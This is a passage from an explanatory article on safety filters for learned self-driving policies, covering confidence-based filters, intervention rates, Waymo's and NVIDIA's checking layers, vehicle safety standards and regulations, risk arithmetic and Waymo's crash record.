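| Depends on confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 30.8 s |

For the low-grip laps, Borquez and Fisac reduced the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6 without giving the filter the new value. The car crashed ten times and ran out of time twice with the permissive filter, but it completed every lap with the confidence-based filter and was half a second faster than with the cautious one. They call these results preliminary, and sixty laps without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 5% per lap.

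The confidence measure cannot detect friction. It worked here because the sharp bends, where low grip mattered most, also looked unfamiliar. On a familiar bend covered in black ice, the scan would look normal and confidence would stay high, so the filter would be most permissive just when its model was wrong. A closed lane that looks open would cause the same problem. In such cases, the policy is wrong but its confidence is high, so a filter that relies on that confidence leaves less margin than a fixed cautious filter would.

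Engineers can limit the danger by choosing a top setting that would be acceptable even if confidence were always high. They could also measure grip separately and make the filter more cautious when either grip or confidence is low. Both methods reduce the time saved.

### What intervention rates can show

Engineers can count how often the filter changes the policy's actions. If the filter's assumptions hold and it intervenes only when necessary, a drive without interventions shows that the policy kept the car in the safe set by itself. As with any run without failures, a short drive is only weak evidence that the policy will rarely need the filter in the future.

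A high rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the filter's settings. In the earlier example of a car closing on a slower leader, a policy that starts to brake firmly at a gap of 80 m would trigger the time-gap filter with k = 0.1 but not with k = 1. The rate also depends on what the engineers count. If a policy always proposes to drive faster, a minute behind a slow lorry can produce 1,200 changed actions at 20 cycles a second, while a lane change into an occupied lane might produce ten. It is better to count separate events and record the size of each correction and how much room remained.

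A low correction rate isn't evidence that the policy can handle closed lanes, missed vehicles or any other hazard that the filter doesn't check or can't detect. Training can also lower the rate without improving safety equally everywhere, especially if the reward penalises corrections.

A working filter changes where the car goes next, which can hide what the policy would have done. Xu and Alrifaee avoided this by letting the vehicles carry out the policy's own actions and calculating the corrections a filter would have made. Their measure, based on the size of those corrections, was 1.3% for the policy trained with the barrier reward, 1.9% for the one trained with the reward based on time to collision and 10.0% for the one trained with the reward based on distance. The comparison favours the first policy because they trained it on the same barrier condition that they used to measure it.

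The intervention rate need not change in proportion to how dangerous the policy is without the filter. In the fine-tuning stage of the November 2026 comparison by Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, the share of actions that the filter changed fell by just over half, while collisions with the filter off fell by about 95%. The intervention rate is therefore most useful for comparing versions of a policy on the same roads with the same filter. If it rises after a software update, engineers can look at where the new interventions happened and collect training data there.

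## What deployed systems use and what evidence they need

Some companies run a checking layer alongside a learned driving model, but they publish far less about it than researchers publish about their own filters. Most evidence about deployed cars therefore comes from safety documents and crash statistics.

### Checking layers in commercial cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large learned model with two encoders. One quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data, and the other, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer verifies those trajectories.

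Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer "a separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

Set-based online verification is the research design most similar to Waymo's layer, because it also accepts or rejects whole trajectories. But Waymo does not say whether its layer computes every position that other vehicles could reach, whether anyone has proved that a safe trajectory will always remain, what the car does after a rejection, or how often rejections happen. A "physics-based constraint" could be anything from a cap on sideways acceleration to a full safe set, so there is no basis for calling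 the layer a barrier filter.

It also matters which part of the layer is learned. If a network only suggests alternatives and ordinary arithmetic checks them, the check could still have a proof. But if a network decides what counts as safe, the layer has the same gap as a learned barrier function.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo also says the learned model's list of objects and road features helps make validation possible. The layer may therefore miss the same vehicles as the model it checks, unless it has its own detector that Waymo hasn't described.

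NVIDIA takes a similar approach in its DRIVE AV software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A network trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, does the core driving. A "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits what the car may do. "Classical" normally means hand-designed algorithms, which are easier to analyse. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcement how the two stacks settle a disagreement.

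The CLA system is level 2 driver assistance, so a human must supervise it throughout. Its safety stack can rely on that person to handle some situations it misses, while Waymo's layer works in a car with no driver.

One method from the research, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, does appear in NVIDIA's public documents. Topan, Anand and colleagues write in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that some of their analysis tools use it to work out which obstacles matter for a driving task. These tools examine recorded and simulated drives afterwards and don't correct the car's actions on the road.

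### The case for end-to-end learning

Other developers rely mainly on the learned model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

Their strongest argument is that nobody can write down everything a good driver takes into account. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company once preferred separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). For the cardboard box in the fast lane, a distance inequality requires the same clearance as for an engine block, while a network trained on human driving can learn how people weigh a small bump against a lorry close behind.

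Wayve argues that a single network also adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods given more data and computing power have tended to overtake methods built on human expertise.

Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the company had found purely end-to-end designs not safe enough for a service of its size. Waymo has driven far more without a human than most rivals, which makes its claim more credible. But it also benefits commercially if regulators adopt standards that favour a long record and expensive sensors. Axios concludes that the debate remains open.

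The technical difference is smaller than it appears from the argument. Waymo trains its own model end to end, and Wayve's diagrams include a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. A filter can also supervise an end-to-end policy, since the filter's safety theorem covers any source of actions. However, the filter needs a state estimate, which a network that outputs only steering and braking doesn't supply. The developer then has to add a second perception system, which costs more but avoids some of the errors that the filter would otherwise share with the policy.

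### How a filter enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk of a system is acceptable. Three standards for road vehicles shape most of the argument about a learned driver, and each covers a different source of danger:

| Standard | What it covers | Example involving a filter |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | The filter's processor freezes |
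| ISO 21448 | A design that isn't good enough, even with nothing broken | The filter assumes dry-road braking in the rain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use AI | A perception network had too few roadworks in its training data |

Hess and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for logic that supervises and limits an AI component, possibly with backup functions that don't use AI. A safety filter fits that description well. A safety case for the time-gap filter might proceed as follows:

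1. Analyse the hazards, such as hitting the vehicle ahead, and set an acceptable rate for each.
2. Specify the operational design domain, including the speeds, weather and road types.
3. Express the safety requirement as a condition on the state, here h ≥ 0.
4. Prove that the filter maintains this condition for stated limits on braking, delay, sensor error and the behaviour of other drivers.
5. Show by measurement that those limits hold throughout the domain.
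6. Show that the computer runs the filter correctly and on time, and that the car responds safely if it doesn't.

The filter contributes most to steps 3 and 4. Hess and colleagues stress that it doesn't identify hazards or validate the domain, so the proof won't catch errors made in the first two steps. They expect the filter to reduce testing because one proof can cover a class of similar situations, but they say how much it would do so is an open question. They also warn that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller it protects.

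Assessors can also approve a company's safety process before anyone has shown how safe the resulting system is. According to Topan and colleagues, the certification company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's safety planning for a driverless system, including its testing strategy, against all three standards. That assessment shows that NVIDIA has a sound plan for collecting evidence, but not how often the car will crash.

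### What a filter does to the risk

The product of four factors introduced earlier, R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S), shows how much a filter could contribute. Suppose a learned policy behaves hazardously 0.001 times an hour, or once every 1,000 hours. Suppose also that one such event in ten becomes critical, one critical event in ten can't be controlled, and one uncontrolled event in ten causes severe harm. The rate of severe harm is then

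0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ an hour,

or once every million hours.

Suppose we add a filter that works perfectly whenever its assumptions hold, but they fail in 1% of critical events. If nobody can control those events, P(C) falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the rate of harm falls to 10⁻⁷ an hour. The filter reduces the risk by a factor of ten, and reducing it further requires assumptions that hold in more critical events, not a better proof.

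The 1% is a share of critical events, not of driving time. Assumptions about grip and visibility fail mostly in bad weather, when critical events are also more common. A filter whose assumptions hold for 99% of driving time could therefore fail in 10% of critical events, in which case P(C) would still be 0.1 and the risk would be unchanged.

The filter's own mistakes add to the total risk. If it brakes hard without reason once every 10,000 hours, and the other three factors are again 0.1 each, the needless braking causes severe harm 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which doubles the remaining risk. Topan and colleagues give the same rate, one false activation of emergency braking at high speed every 10,000 hours, as an example of a safety requirement. At a steady 67 miles per hour, that is one false activation every 670,000 miles.

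Splitting the risk this way can shorten the testing. A developer needs about 30 million hours of driving without severe harm to show directly, with 95% confidence, that such harm happens at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Showing with the same confidence that the filter's assumptions fail in at most 1% of critical events takes about 300 critical events without a failure. With the numbers above, a critical event occurs once every 10,000 hours, so 300 would take three million hours on the road. A test track or simulator can produce them much faster, but the developer then has to show that the staged events are as difficult as real ones, and must still estimate the other three factors.

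### Rules for automated highway driving

European law gives numerical values for some of these quantities. Hess and colleagues identify Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 as the rule for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The regulation includes an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which manufacturers could use.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, from 2020, limited the system to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

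The original text defines which cut-ins the car must survive. If v_rel is the closing speed in m/s, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds,

as long as the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s and it doesn't slow down. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of about 12 m. The requirement doesn't apply to closer cut-ins.

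A separate rule sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is equivalent to a time gap of 1.6 s. After another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore this distance without braking harshly, except in an emergency. The time-gap filter in Nashville worked in much the same way but used a longer gap.

The regulation also contains driver models that help decide which collisions are preventable. The first represents a careful, competent human who takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². The 2022 amendment added a second, the fuzzy safety model, which starts braking gently when a situation becomes risky, before it becomes an emergency.

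These models set a less strict standard than a barrier function. The car has to do at least as well as a reference driver in a given cut-in, whereas forward invariance requires that it never leave the safe set. A car could therefore pass every cut-in test without a filter, or fail one despite having a proven filter if the proof assumed stronger brakes than the car has.

US federal rules require no comparable approval before sale, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. California controls driverless cars through permits, which allowed it to remove Waymo from the freeways without showing that any filter or model had failed.

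### What road hours prove

Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles also works for hours. With 95% confidence, a drive of t hours without a failure rules out only failure rates above 3.0/t per hour. The RAV4's 1.17 hours in congested traffic therefore rule out only collision rates above about 2.6 per hour. Adding the 1.9 hours from the earlier test lowers that limit to about one per hour.

Human drivers have a fatal crash once every one to ten million hours, depending on the region, according to Topan and colleagues. They describe a common target for automated cars of one per 10 to 100 million hours. The extra factor of ten is a rough allowance for the drunk and otherwise impaired drivers in the human average, and for other uncertainties. The table shows how much driving some of these targets would need:

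| Claim | Target | Hours without a failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No false emergency braking at high speed | One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| No serious conflict while crossing traffic at an intersection | One per 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
| No fatal crash | One per 10 million hours | 30 million |
| No fatal crash, stricter target | One per 100 million hours | 300 million |

A single failure raises each figure by more than half, because the multiplier goes from 3.0 to 4.7. The hours must also come from the kind of driving the claim covers. For example, Topan and colleagues note that a dataset with too many highway miles can't support a claim about urban intersections.

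They recommend combining road tests with simulation and with data from customers' cars after release. To check a simulator, engineers rerun a recorded drive with the same software and sensor data and measure how much the result differs from what happened on the road. Engineers repeat the check as the car and the simulator change, and include the difference in the safety argument. Such a check might have caught the mismatch between simulator and specification that made the "brake" action speed up a simulated car.

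A car that is safe on average can still be dangerous to a particular group. Topan and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that is safer than human drivers overall but mostly hits pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Road workers wear such vests, so a developer would want separate results for construction zones even if the overall results looked excellent.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own data is by far the largest body of evidence from driverless cars, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. The cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

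The comparison includes every crash regardless of fault, even those in which another driver ran into a stopped Waymo. The human injury figure is corrected for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which makes the reduction look larger. But crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, without any such correction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough to report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

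This is strong evidence that the whole system performs well on city streets, but much weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo excludes freeways from the human benchmark, explaining that it has only "limited miles" on them, so the 82% isn't a freeway result. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, suspended them in May and brought them back from late July. Only about six months of that service fell within the period.

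It is also risky to extend the figure to freeways, because most of the injury crashes Waymo avoided were of kinds that are rare there. Of the 841 avoided, about 530, or 63%, were at intersections or involved pedestrians or cyclists. For rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways, the reduction was 48%, which is still large but comes from streets where the cars drive more slowly.

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumes one unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases to get a larger sample. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and software make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether new software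 is ready, and uses the crash record as a check after release.

The crash record can't show how much the validation layer contributes, because the cars also benefit from the learned driver, overlapping sensors, detailed maps and remote staff. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Without the layer, the rate might have been 0.7, in which case the layer prevents almost nothing, or five, in which case it prevents most injury crashes.

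To tell these apart, Waymo could publish how often the layer rejects a trajectory and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. It would also need to count the dangerous trajectories that the layer accepted. The results would apply to Waymo's layer, whose algorithm is undisclosed, and would provide little evidence about how well a barrier function with a two-second time gap works.
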